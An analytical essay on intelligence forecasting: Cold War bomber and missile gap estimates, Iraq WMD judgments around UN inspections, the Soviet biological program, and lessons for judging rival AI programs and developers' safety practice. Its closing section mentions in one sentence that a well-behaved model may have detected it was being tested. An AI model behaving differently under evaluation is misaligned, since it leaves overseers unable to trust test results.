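Foreigners could hardly travel in the Soviet Union, and for most of the 1950s Western agencies had no well-placed spy in its missile program. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the former CIA analysts Bird and Bird blame the errors in the estimates on Soviet secrecy and deception, thin intelligence and biased analysis. They also reprint an internal CIA history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, and a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, who puts more weight on the interests of the armed services.

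### The Moscow air displays

American officers posted to the Moscow embassy as air attachés got their best view of new Soviet bombers at public air shows. The Bison, a four-engine jet that seemed comparable to the American B-52, first appeared at the May Day parade in 1954. At the Aviation Day display on July 13, 1955, the attachés counted ten Bisons, then nine, then another nine. Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice the 28 Bisons it had apparently flown.

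CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* gives lower figures, with the display suggesting at least 20 aircraft and analysts inferring a fleet of up to 40. The same ten planes had apparently circled the reviewing stand in different formations, and they were probably all the Bisons that existed. Kaplan notes that nobody has confirmed this trick, and that the Soviets may simply have flown every Bison they had. Either way, the analysts wrongly assumed that there were more Bisons than the ones in the display.

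The agencies raised their forecasts sharply after the displays. In 1954 they had expected the Soviet Union to have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. In March 1956 they expected it to have 400 Bisons by then, plus 300 Bears, a propeller-driven heavy bomber that had also appeared in July 1955. They estimated that about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears were in service at the time.

### Floor space and target lists

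All the Bisons came from the Fili plant in Moscow. The attachés couldn't go in, but they could hear and often see the finished bombers take off for a nearby air base. Analysts at home measured the plant's floor space on aerial photographs the Germans had taken during the war, and estimated how many bombers an efficient factory of that size could build.

Kaplan describes three further assumptions in Bird and Bird. Air Force analysts thought that Fili worked two shifts, that its workers would get faster with practice, and that the Soviets would open a second plant once Fili reached its peak. American aircraft makers had a rule of thumb that practice cut the labor needed per aircraft by about a fifth each time total output doubled. By that rule, the 64th aircraft takes about a quarter of the labor of the first (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26), so the same workers can build nearly four times as fast. If a second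 shift and a second plant each double output as well, an analyst could project about a fifteenfold rise in the early production rate without seeing another aircraft.

The forecast also depended on what American analysts thought the Soviets needed. According to Kaplan, American targeting studies had found that Moscow would need about 500 intercontinental bombers to hit the targets it supposedly wanted to destroy, and the factory calculation gave a similar number. The two results seemed to support each other, though neither was evidence of a Soviet plan. The March 1956 estimate, reprinted by the CIA, supports Kaplan's account of the method, since it gives Soviet "requirements" as one basis for the forecast.

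The agencies acknowledged that they couldn't estimate the planned size of the bomber force "with a confidence that satisfies us", and that Moscow might decide to concentrate on missiles instead, which it later did. But their forecast gave single figures, 400 and 300, with no range.

### Photographs and tail numbers

The U-2, an American spy plane that flew above the reach of Soviet fighters, made its first flights over the Soviet Union in July 1956. The Air Force claimed at the time that the Soviets had almost 100 Bison bombers. According to CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*, the U-2's photographs proved this wrong and settled the controversy.

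In a special estimate of 1957, the agencies counted 40 Bisons and 35 Bears as of October 1956, the same as in January, yet they raised their forecast to 500 Bisons by mid-1960. To reach that number, the Soviets would have had to add about ten Bisons a month, although by the agencies' own count the fleet hadn't grown between January and October 1956. The photographs had limited what anyone could claim about the current fleet, but the forecast still depended on assumptions about factories and Soviet aims.

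Edward Proctor, who ran a CIA division that studied the Soviet economy, challenged those assumptions. His team was entitled to bomber data because it estimated Soviet military spending, and it knew how Soviet factories numbered their goods. In photographs of bombers at Fili, the tail numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. This pattern suggested that Fili built Bisons in batches of five, rather than the ten the Air Force had assumed, and therefore produced about half as many.

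A second set of markings gave the date of manufacture. The aircraft with numbers ending in 24 and 31 were built about as far apart in time as those ending in 22 and 24, so the plant did not have time to build another six between 24 and 31.

The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. If each batch had contained ten aircraft, half the aircraft would have carried the missing numbers. The chance of photographing five different aircraft at random and seeing none of those numbers would be about 3 percent, and with ten aircraft about 0.1 percent. So even a small sample would have been strong evidence against batches of ten, unless the Soviets had skipped numbers on purpose or kept some of the bombers out of sight.

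| Forecast | For | Bisons | Bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies together, 1954 | mid-1959 | about 100 jet heavy bombers | — |
| Agencies together, March 1956 | mid-1959 | 400 | 300 |
| Agencies together, 1957 | mid-1960 | 500 | 300 |
| Air Force, highest figure | about 1960 | 600–800 | — |
| Later found | — | fewer than 100 ever built | about 100 in service |

By 1958 the agencies had cut their bomber forecasts to nearly realistic levels. The CIA credits better analysis and new sources. Kaplan thinks the cut became acceptable only after the Soviets launched a satellite in October 1957. In his view, the agencies could then still believe that Moscow wanted a huge force to attack America, but expect it to consist of missiles instead of bombers. Before the launch, Proctor's evidence had persuaded his own team and some of the staff who drafted the national estimates, but not Allen Dulles, the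 CIA's director, who was reluctant to overrule the Air Force about aircraft. This supports Kaplan on the timing.

### Five hundred missiles

On August 26, 1957, the Soviet news agency TASS announced the successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead from the Soviet Union to the United States. The same type of rocket, which Americans called the SS-6, put the satellite Sputnik into orbit on October 4. The United States had no working ICBM yet, so the Soviet Union really was ahead in testing.

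In early November a committee of outside experts led by Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who had chaired the Ford Foundation, gave President Dwight Eisenhower a secret report. The Gaither report warned that by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might be able to destroy most of the bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), America's nuclear bomber force, before they could take off. It recommended raising the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600 and spending about $44 billion over five years, more than half of it on fallout shelters. Its main points soon leaked. Kaplan says the committee's members could not have known how little evidence supported the missile forecasts.

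On November 12 the agencies jointly estimated that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or by the end of 1961 if they rushed. Some SAC intelligence officers thought the number might be 1,000. The United States planned to have 24 by 1960 and 65 by 1961. The "missile gap" was the difference between these American plans and the forecast of Soviet missiles.

Kaplan argues that Air Force intelligence more or less took its old forecast of 500 bombers and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". The matching number suggests copying, but analysts who started from the same list of American targets could also have arrived at a similar number for either weapon. Either way, the figure was based on what Americans thought the Soviets needed.

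The number of Soviet tests soon stopped matching the forecast. An American radar in Turkey could follow launches from the Soviet test ranges, and by the summer of 1958 the CIA had counted only six ICBM tests, with none for some time. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which built the American Atlas missile, pointed out that a missile needed about 20 tests before it was ready. He reasoned that the Soviets must have tested more than six if they were going to have 100 ICBMs by 1959 or 1960, so someone was misleading Dulles. Lanphier was right that the two numbers were inconsistent, but the error was in the forecast. An interagency committee investigated his claim, found nothing to support it, and suspected that his Air Force sources had included tests of shorter-range missiles.

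In August 1959 a panel of missile experts led by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft reviewed the evidence for Dulles. The panel had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests since its last meeting, in November 1958, but there had been 15. It concluded that the Soviet program was "deliberate", not a crash effort. The shortage of tests changed the panel's view of the pace much more than its view of the eventual force, and it still thought the Soviets might have as many as 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

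### From output to deployment

The agencies' next major missile estimate, approved in February 1960, was the first to use launchers as its main measure. A missile can't be fired without a launcher, and launchers take longer to build because they need fuel equipment, communications and trained crews. Counting launchers was an improvement, but the forecast still started from assumed factory output, with one assembly plant at the low end of the range and two at the high end. Nobody had yet identified a working ICBM site outside the test range.

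The step from factory output to deployment caused a political dispute. In 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, because the agencies now based their estimates on what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the Senate's inquiry, demanded to know why the basis had changed. Dulles answered that it hadn't changed entirely, and that his analysts had learned more about the program the Soviets were actually carrying out.

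The agencies later concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had chosen to deploy only a few SS-6s and wait for a smaller missile. The SS-6 flew well, but it needed enormous support facilities and ran on extremely cold fuel that couldn't stay in its tanks for long. American analysts didn't know about this decision, the one that mattered most, so they saw the tests continue and expected wide deployment to follow. Hyland's panel had been asked whether some of the tests might be for space rockets, and the SS-6 later became the Soviet Union's main space launcher.

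Neither factory capacity nor Soviet intentions alone could have given analysts the right answer. Forecasts based on what the factories could build were far too high, and forecasting what Moscow intended required knowledge of a secret decision.

In June 1961 Roger Hilsman, head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, asked for the estimate to give both the largest force the Soviets could have and the force they probably had. Readers could then have seen how much of the difference between the two came from a judgment about Soviet choices.

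### The missile forecasts and the count

By August 1960 the agencies disagreed so much that they published three separate forecasts, labeled A, B and C. CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists them by agency. The table below gives the number of ICBMs on launchers, except for the 1957 figure, which counts missiles. Dashes mark years without a stated figure, and the last row gives the actual number of launchers, as analysts later established it.

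| Date of estimate | Agency | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1957 | Joint | — | 500 by year's end | — |
| February 1960 | Joint | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960 | Air Force | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 | — | 400 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | 200 | — | 700 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | — | 200 |
| June 1961 | Joint | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
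| June 1961 | State Department | 75–125 | 150–300 | 200–450 |
| June 1961 | Air Force | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| June 1961 | Army and Navy | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | Joint | 10–25 (in September) | — | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | about 50 | about 100 | about 250 |
| **Later count** | | **4** | **38** | **91** |

The agencies also overestimated the current number of launchers. In February 1960 they expected 35 by the middle of that year, but there were four.

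The United States lost its best source between the estimates of February and August 1960. On May 1 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph Plesetsk, a suspected ICBM site, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended. The forecasts for mid-1963 ranged from 350 to 640 in February and from 200 to 700 in August, and Parkinson and Potter write that the August estimate increased uncertainty. The wider range is consistent with the loss of visibility, but Kaplan dates the low Army and Navy figures to February. If he is right, the range was already nearly as wide before the plane was shot down.

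### What ended the missile gap

The Corona satellite photographed the Soviet Union from orbit and dropped its film by parachute. Its first successful mission, in August 1960, brought back more usable pictures of the country than all 24 U-2 flights. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground. A mission that December photographed Plesetsk. To disprove a missile gap, analysts had to show that there were no launchers in the places where the Soviets could have put them. That took many missions, because pictures of a single site could show only that some launchers existed.

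Oleg Penkovskiy, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, helped analysts interpret the gaps in the pictures. He first met his British and American contacts in April 1961 and told them that the Soviet ICBM force was practically nonexistent and that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was bluffing. He added that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles, because so much of the economy was working to build them.

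A disaster at the test range provided another clue. On October 25, 1960, Moscow Radio reported that the commander of the Soviet missile forces had died in an air crash. Analysts noticed an unusual number of flights into Tyuratam, the ICBM test range, where testing then stopped for three months. They gradually worked out that a new type of missile had exploded on the ground. If the Soviets were in a hurry to replace the SS-6, they probably hadn't planned to build hundreds of SS-6s.

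The June 1961 estimate still put the number of launchers at 50 to 100. Satellite photographs from that summer revealed more sites and ruled out many suspected ones. On September 6, General Charles Cabell, the CIA's deputy director, sent the White House a memorandum that called the June figure "probably too high". The State Department has since published the memorandum.

Two weeks later the agencies cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. Its text, published in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), explains how they chose the range. The low end assumed that the Soviets had only a few launchers at the test range and one other site. The high end allowed for a few undiscovered sites, because the agencies had good coverage of only a little more than half of the likeliest areas. If the later count of four for mid-1961 also held in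 September, the true number was still below the range. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* quotes the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg as saying that the 1961 estimate gave "exactly four" missiles, but that figure comes from the later count.

The agencies also changed how they forecast. They now started from launch sites under construction, with eight launchers at each:

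High forecast for mid-1963 = 25 existing launchers + 12 sites × 8 = 121

Low forecast for mid-1963 = 10 existing launchers + 8 sites × 8 = 74

The analysts rounded these figures to 75 and 125, and the true figure was 91. They still had to guess how many sites they had missed and how many more the Soviets would start by the end of the year. But a site already under construction is much better evidence of a decision than factory space that could be used for something else.

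### Five causes of error

Every agency was working with incomplete evidence. The U-2 hadn't covered all the railway lines that ICBMs would have to travel on, partly because Eisenhower stopped the flights over the Soviet Union for 16 months in the middle of the controversy. He was responding to Soviet protests and hoped for arms control talks. Still, the analysts had more evidence than these gaps suggest. In the spring of 1960 an interagency group examined about 95 suspected launch areas and confirmed only the test range. Roland Inlow, the CIA's leading missile analyst after Proctor, calculated that a large program might need up to 500,000 construction workers. Gaps in the photographs could explain why nobody had seen a launcher, but not why there was no sign of this workforce or the factories supplying it.

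Khrushchev's bluff made the high forecasts more believable, but it probably did more to keep them high than to create them. On February 5, 1959, he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs, and in June the CIA's analysts accepted this as fact. The agencies had already forecast 500 missiles in 1957, and in 1959 they also decided that the program was not a crash effort.

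The armed services had a financial interest in the estimates. A large Soviet missile force justified more American bombers and missiles, which meant more money for the Air Force and less for the Army and Navy. The Air Force's forecast for mid-1963 was the highest in every estimate that recorded its dissent. The Air Force also kept its list of suspected launch sites from the other agencies until an interagency committee demanded the evidence. SAC's intelligence officers even argued that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and medieval monasteries. But the CIA, which had no missiles to pay for, was still forecasting 150 launchers for mid-1961 in August 1960. Service interests explain the Air Force's position better than they explain the error that all the agencies shared.

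Party politics mainly spread the high figures. Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat who hoped to run for president in 1960, got his information from Lanphier, his former assistant. Congress didn't know about the U-2 or the disagreements between agencies, so Eisenhower's denials sounded complacent. He had better grounds for them than he could reveal. In 1958 he had asked an aide what had become of the bomber gap and learned how much of it rested on assumptions about shifts and second factories. Politics may also have affected the analysis. Parkinson and Potter say that the Senate's hostile questioning of Dulles influenced the next several estimates, though the CIA's immediate response was to put about 30 analysts on the problem full time.

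Earlier surprises made low estimates look reckless. The Soviets tested their first atomic bomb in August 1949, when American agencies thought 1953 was the most likely date. The Bison bomber and Sputnik had also come as shocks. Other agencies were inclined to dismiss the Navy's low missile figures because its head of intelligence, Keith Brewer, had refused for years to believe that the 1949 test had happened. They had good reason to distrust his judgment, but the Navy's missile figures were closer to the true number than those of the other agencies.

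### Lower estimates from the same evidence

Secrecy alone does not explain the missile gap, because agencies with the same evidence made different forecasts. In August 1960, the Army and Navy expected the Soviet Union to have 50 launchers in mid-1961, while the CIA expected 150 and the Air Force 200. By June 1961, the Army and Navy had correctly lowered their estimate to "a few", while the Air Force estimated at least 120. The agencies disagreed mainly about Soviet aims. The Air Force thought the Soviet Union was seeking decisive superiority, and most of the others thought it would settle for less.

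This test is flawed because the Air Force had held back some of the evidence. The Army and Navy also had their own budgets to protect, so they may have been closer to the truth because it suited them. Proctor's work on the Bison is a better test. His team used photographs that were also available to the Air Force, asked a question about numbering that the Air Force hadn't asked, and halved the estimate of Bison output.

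Even the Army and Navy forecast of 50 was more than 12 times too high. The agencies all overestimated the Soviet force because they assumed that the missile the Soviets were testing was the one they would deploy. Secrecy contributed by hiding the Soviet decision to deploy only a few SS-6s, but it could just as easily have led the agencies to underestimate the force.

The agencies did much better with shorter-range missiles, which the Soviet government was trying just as hard to hide. In September 1961 they estimated that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. This was almost the same as the June figure, even after the new photographs, although the agencies found that Moscow ultimately wanted more of these missiles than they had supposed. They had watched dozens of medium-range tests over several years, and the Soviets really were deploying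 these missiles in large numbers, so the usual method of inferring deployment from testing worked.

Secrecy within the American government also kept lower estimates from people who could have used them. RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, studied whether SAC's bombers would survive a surprise attack. After 1958 its analysts could no longer see the joint estimates and got their figures only from the Air Force. They thought they were being careful by testing their conclusions against attacks by 150 or 250 missiles as well as 500. They didn't know that the Army and Navy expected only 50 in mid-1961, a force too small to threaten most of SAC's bases.

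## Inferring hidden programs after inspectors leave

Iraq is a more direct test than the missile gap of what happens to an intelligence estimate when inspectors leave. The United States could draw on more than seven years of United Nations inspections in Iraq, which ended in December 1998 and resumed in November 2002. The missile gap forecasters had never had inspectors in the Soviet Union.

### The surprises of 1991 and 1995

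After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. A UN commission called UNSCOM and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent inspectors to find and destroy them. The inspectors uncovered a large nuclear weapons program that the IAEA had missed on regular visits before the war. American intelligence agencies had missed much of it too. In November 1990 they did not expect Iraq to have a bomb before the late 1990s, because they hadn't detected a coordinated program, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), the report on Iraq by a presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb.

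A second surprise came in August 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, defected to Jordan. Before the war, American agencies had thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 liters of biological agents. Iraq now admitted to making about 30,000 liters and to arming 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with such agents. Kamil also told UN officials that Iraq had destroyed its weapons after the war. He was largely right, but the disclosures about what Iraq had hidden made a deeper impression.

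Analysts had now underestimated Iraq twice. By 1998 they had good reason to doubt that a lack of evidence meant a lack of weapons.

### The estimates before and after

The inspectors left Iraq in mid-December 1998, after the government stopped cooperating and just before American and British forces bombed the country. The table compares what American agencies believed in the late 1990s with their October 2002 estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002). The last column gives the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion.

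| Program | Late 1990s | October 2002 | Found after the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | No firm evidence of a restart; five to seven years needed to make material for a bomb | Restarted, in the view of most agencies; a bomb likely by 2007 to 2009 | Ended in 1991 |
| Chemical | Hidden equipment and ingredients; limited production possible within weeks of sanctions and inspections ending | Production under way; probably 100 to 500 metric tons in stock | Undeclared stocks destroyed in 1991; no sign of production since |
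| Biological | Parts of the program still hidden; production likely to wait until sanctions or inspections eased | Weapons in stock; most of the program larger and more advanced than before 1991 | Stocks probably destroyed in 1991 and 1992; main plant destroyed in 1996 |

The inspectors' departure by itself changed the agencies' judgments about Iraq's nuclear and chemical programs very little. In 1999 the agencies noted that Iraq had more opportunity to work in secret, but in December 2000 they still saw no major step toward restarting the nuclear program. They did become more suspicious of the biological program in 1999, when they concluded that Iraq was probably developing agents again, though they had no reliable intelligence that it was producing any.

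The larger jumps in the estimates followed three new but weak pieces of evidence: an engineer's account of mobile laboratories in 2000, a shipment of aluminum tubes in 2001 and satellite photographs of trucks in 2002. Inspectors in the country could have visited the engineer's workplace, the rocket factory and the truck depots, so much of the harm from their absence came from leaving this evidence unchecked.

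American agencies had little to replace the inspectors with. The WMD Commission found that after 1998 the CIA had no dedicated sources of its own in Iraq reporting on weapons of mass destruction. A review group working for the CIA concluded that the analysis relied heavily on information from before late 1998. The Senate Intelligence Committee criticized the agencies for depending too much on UN inspectors and failing to prepare for their loss. When senators asked for a full joint assessment in September 2002, the agencies had not written one since December 2000, according to the committee's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* (2004). They finished the new one by October 1.

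### How missing stocks became presumed stocks

In July 1998 inspectors found an Iraqi air force document on the war with Iran. It recorded that Iraq had dropped about 13,000 chemical bombs, but Iraq had claimed to have used 19,500. The missing 6,500 bombs would have held roughly 1,000 metric tons of chemical agent. Iraq might have hidden them, destroyed them without keeping records, or miscounted what it dropped. Iraqi officials wouldn't let the inspectors keep the document, which made it look more likely that Iraq had hidden the bombs.

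Working largely from gaps like this one in Iraq's accounts, the agencies estimated in 1999 that Iraq had 10 to 100 metric tons of chemical agents and could make another 200 from ingredients it hadn't accounted for. In October 2002 they raised their estimate of the stock to at least 100 tons, the top of the earlier range, and possibly 500. They based the upper figure partly on the size of Iraq's stocks before 1991, and admitted they had "little specific information" about its current stock.

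They also wrote that Iraq had added much of this stock in the past year. Their main evidence was satellite photographs of tanker trucks at ammunition depots. Iraq had used the same type of truck for chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts concluded that the trucks were carrying chemical weapons, that Iraq must have distributed such weapons to its forces, and that it must have resumed production. If each step had an 80 percent chance of being right given the one before, the last would have only about a 51 percent chance (0.8³). The WMD Commission calls this error "layering", because analysts built each judgment on the previous one without accounting for its uncertainty.

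The trucks also seemed to appear at the depots more often from March 2002, when American satellites began photographing the depots more frequently. Not all the analysts knew about the increase in photographs. If a truck is at a depot one day in ten, 10 photographs will show it about once and 30 will show it about three times, even though nothing at the depot has changed. Such trucks could also carry water or fight fires. After the war, imagery analysts looked again at one of the most suspicious depots and concluded that the activity had been ordinary maintenance and supply.

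### Curveball and the aluminum tubes

The story of the mobile laboratories came from an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany whom American intelligence code-named Curveball. German intelligence wouldn't let American officers question him but shared the results of its own interviews. The Pentagon's human intelligence service circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001 without trying to vet him, because it considered itself only a conduit. The October 2002 estimate attributed the laboratories to several sources. The other sources had supplied one report each, and the Pentagon had issued a notice in May 2002 labeling one of them a fabricator.

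Satellite photographs conflicted with part of Curveball's story. They showed a wall across the path he said the laboratories used. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. His reports also affected the chemical estimate. One analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think Iraq had little of a chemical program, until Curveball's account reversed that shift. They reasoned that if Iraq was hiding one kind of weapon, it was probably hiding the other. In May 2004, the CIA withdrew his reports as fabricated.

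The agencies disagreed more openly about the tubes. The CIA thought Iraq wanted them as rotors for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed. The Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear laboratories, thought they were for artillery rockets. When the CIA briefed senior officials, it stressed that all the agencies agreed the tubes *could* work in centrifuges, although the dispute was about what Iraq meant to do with them.

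Analysts could have settled much of this without a spy in Baghdad. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq had copied that rocket from an Italian one, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Italian specifications. The agency refused in September 2002 because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. Analysts also treated the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of high priority, although an American manufacturer had quoted the Energy Department $19.27. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. Iraq would have said the same thing whether or not it was true, so the statement should hardly have changed the estimate.

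### How much finding nothing should count

Before the war, the CIA told a senior official that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden", referring to the mobile laboratories. A short calculation exposes the error. Let p be the chance of a hidden program before a search, and d the chance that the search would find the program if it existed. Assume that the search never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, then

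Chance of a program = p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)

| Chance before the search | After a poor search (d = 10%) | After a fair search (d = 50%) | After a good search (d = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% |
| 80% | 78% | 67% | 29% |
| 95% | 94% | 90% | 66% |

An analyst who is 80 percent sure that a rival has a hidden program should still be 78 percent sure after a poor search finds nothing, but only 29 percent sure after a good search finds nothing. The agencies had few sources between 1999 and 2002, so they were right not to be much reassured when they saw nothing.

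However well a country hides things, a fruitless search never raises the chance that it has a program. A search is certain to find nothing if there is no program, so finding nothing can't be more likely when there is one. If Iraq had hidden its laboratories so well that UNSCOM had no chance of finding them, the fruitless searches would have been worthless as evidence, and the estimate should have stayed the same. Catching Iraqi officials moving equipment could have raised the estimate, because inspectors would have found something.

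Repeated searches that find nothing are stronger evidence than a single search only if they can fail for different reasons. If a program exists and each of ten independent searches has a 20 percent chance of finding it, all ten would miss it about 11 percent of the time. Ten failed searches would therefore lower the estimated probability that the program exists from 80 percent to 30 percent. If Iraq learned of every visit in advance and cleared the site, ten visits might provide no more evidence than one, and the estimate would fall only to 76 percent.

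The CIA's nuclear analysts told the WMD Commission that only specific information from a very well-placed, reliable human source could have persuaded them that Iraq wasn't restarting its program. Almost no search could have met that standard. Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group, thought that only six or seven senior officials probably knew of Saddam's decision to halt the programs.

### The inspectors return

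UN inspectors resumed work in Iraq on November 27, 2002, and carried out more than 700 inspections before they left the following March. They found a few empty chemical warheads and a missile that exceeded the permitted range, as American agencies had reported, but no active nuclear, chemical or biological program. The IAEA concluded that the aluminum tubes were probably for rockets. It also examined documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger, one of which gave the wrong weekday for July 7, 2000, and recognized them at once as forgeries.

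Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director, reported on March 7 that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. Hans Blix, who led the chemical, biological and missile inspectors, was more cautious. In February he told the Security Council about 1,000 tons of chemical agent that were unaccounted for. "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," he said, but he didn't exclude the possibility.

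If these inspections had a 70 percent chance of finding a program, an analyst who thought one was 78 percent likely beforehand should have lowered that to about 52 percent when they found nothing. American agencies instead repeated their figure of 100 to 500 tons in January. In their 2004 review of British intelligence, Butler, Chilcot and colleagues were surprised that neither officials nor agencies re-evaluated their existing intelligence as the negative results came in. Regaining visibility did little good because the agencies were no longer revising their estimates in response to evidence.

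Butler and colleagues also thought that British analysts had overreacted to their earlier underestimates, and that worst-case judgments risked becoming accepted wisdom once they lost their caveats. The American public version is a small example of a lost caveat. The classified estimate begins "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programs. The CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), published three days later, begins "Iraq has continued".

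### Reasonable but too confident

Robert Jervis (2006) argued in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* that the official inquiries suffered from hindsight and political bias. The agencies had ignored negative evidence and failed to test alternative explanations, but in his view their conclusion was still the most plausible one given their evidence. Better methods would mainly have made them less certain of it.

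Saddam had reason to destroy his weapons of mass destruction because he wanted sanctions lifted, but he also wanted to look strong at home and abroad, so it suited him to keep others unsure whether he had. His generals were surprised when he told them in December 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons. Outsiders could hardly have been sure of something his own commanders didn't know, but they could have considered it. The WMD Commission found that in 12 years US intelligence agencies never produced a paper on the possibility that he had destroyed his weapons.

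Jervis's defense is more convincing for chemical and biological weapons than for the nuclear program. Iraq had made and hidden large quantities of both, and nobody could account for all of them. The nuclear judgment depended heavily on what the tubes were for, a technical question that the Energy Department answered correctly at the time. The State Department's intelligence bureau, with access to the same debate, found no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons program and declined to guess when it might have a bomb.

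Political pressure is a competing explanation for the sudden rise in 2002. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the shift suggested, but did not prove, that policymakers' views had begun to influence the agencies. The WMD Commission found no evidence of such pressure, and analysts consistently denied it, but analysts can adjust a judgment to the expected policy without anyone asking them to. According to the commission's own report, the Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear program, and its analyst conceded that the department hadn't wanted to say otherwise before the war.

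### The Soviet program that nobody had found

Intelligence agencies can also miss a program that exists. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which did not provide for routine inspections, and then expanded its program, much of it under a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

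American agencies suspected a weapons accident, but some outside scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. In the early 1990s Meselson and his colleagues were able to visit the city and map the victims. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

By then the West had a better source in Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected in 1989 and prepared the British for their tour of Soviet laboratories. He described a program with tens of thousands of staff, far larger than British or American officials had thought. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992. An analyst who concluded from the lack of proof that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons would have been wrong for well over a decade.

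The extent of earlier searching was a better guide than denials or obstruction, which could not have distinguished Iraq from the Soviet Union because both governments lied to visitors and both had laboratories with innocent uses. Inspectors had spent years in Iraq, destroying plants and installing monitoring equipment, while nobody had inspected Biopreparat before 1991. In the calculation above, d was high for Iraq until 1998 and very low for the Soviet Union, so the same lack of findings should have lowered the estimate much more for Iraq.

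Moscow could also pay for a huge secret program, whereas Iraq's former nuclear scientists were scattering to other jobs as its economy declined. Moscow struggled to explain the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Nothing comparable happened in Iraq after 1991, where the purchases and truck movements had ordinary explanations. British officers could question Pasechnik at length, and the laboratory visits of 1991 supported what he told them. American officers couldn't question Curveball, and the photographs contradicted him. Comparing resources, unexplained events and sources suggests the right conclusion in both cases, but these tests are easier to choose with hindsight, and experts argued about Sverdlovsk for 13 years.

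### AI without a baseline

No inspectors have ever counted China's or the United States' AI chips, or checked a government's account of its training runs. There is no declaration to compare with later evidence, so analysts cannot mistake a gap in one for a hidden stock. They could make a similar error with chip sales records, however. If nobody has traced some chips to a known owner, an analyst might first say they could be in a secret cluster and later presume that they are, much as American agencies did with Iraq's missing bombs.

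The lack of a baseline also makes the calculation harder to use. Inspectors who know what equipment a country once had can give some basis for estimating p and d. In AI, a government would have to guess p, and published estimates of d disagree widely. Failing to find a secret Chinese project should therefore lower, and never raise, Washington's belief that one exists, but nobody can say with confidence by how much.

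Analysts could make much the same mistake with data centers as with the trucks. A government that loses its dialogues with a rival and buys more satellite coverage will see more construction, even if the rival is building no faster. To tell whether construction had sped up, its analysts would need to compare sites they had been photographing at the same rate all along.

Iraq destroyed most of its hidden weapons in 1991 without witnesses and with poor records, and then couldn't prove that it had done so. A government that secretly canceled a dangerous AI project would find this even harder to prove, because model weights are easy to copy and a deleted file leaves nothing to inspect. For a rival to believe it years later, the government would have to let outsiders watch the shutdown.

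## Judging a rival's safety practice and the presumption that it cuts corners

A careful AI developer can't easily prove that it was careful, much as a government that secretly shut down a weapons project can't easily prove that it did so. Most safety work happens before release, so a developer that skips it can have the same data center and publish the same high test scores as one that does it. If a released model behaves well, outsiders can't tell whether it was trained carefully, had a filter added or detected that it was being tested.

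### What each kind of evidence can prove

Outsiders have six main kinds of evidence about safety practice. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and standards | What the state demands | Whether companies comply |
| Company safety frameworks | What the company has promised | Whether it keeps a costly promise |
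| Model reports | Which tests the company says it ran | Tests and results it left out |
| Staff accounts | What some insiders saw | Whether it was typical |
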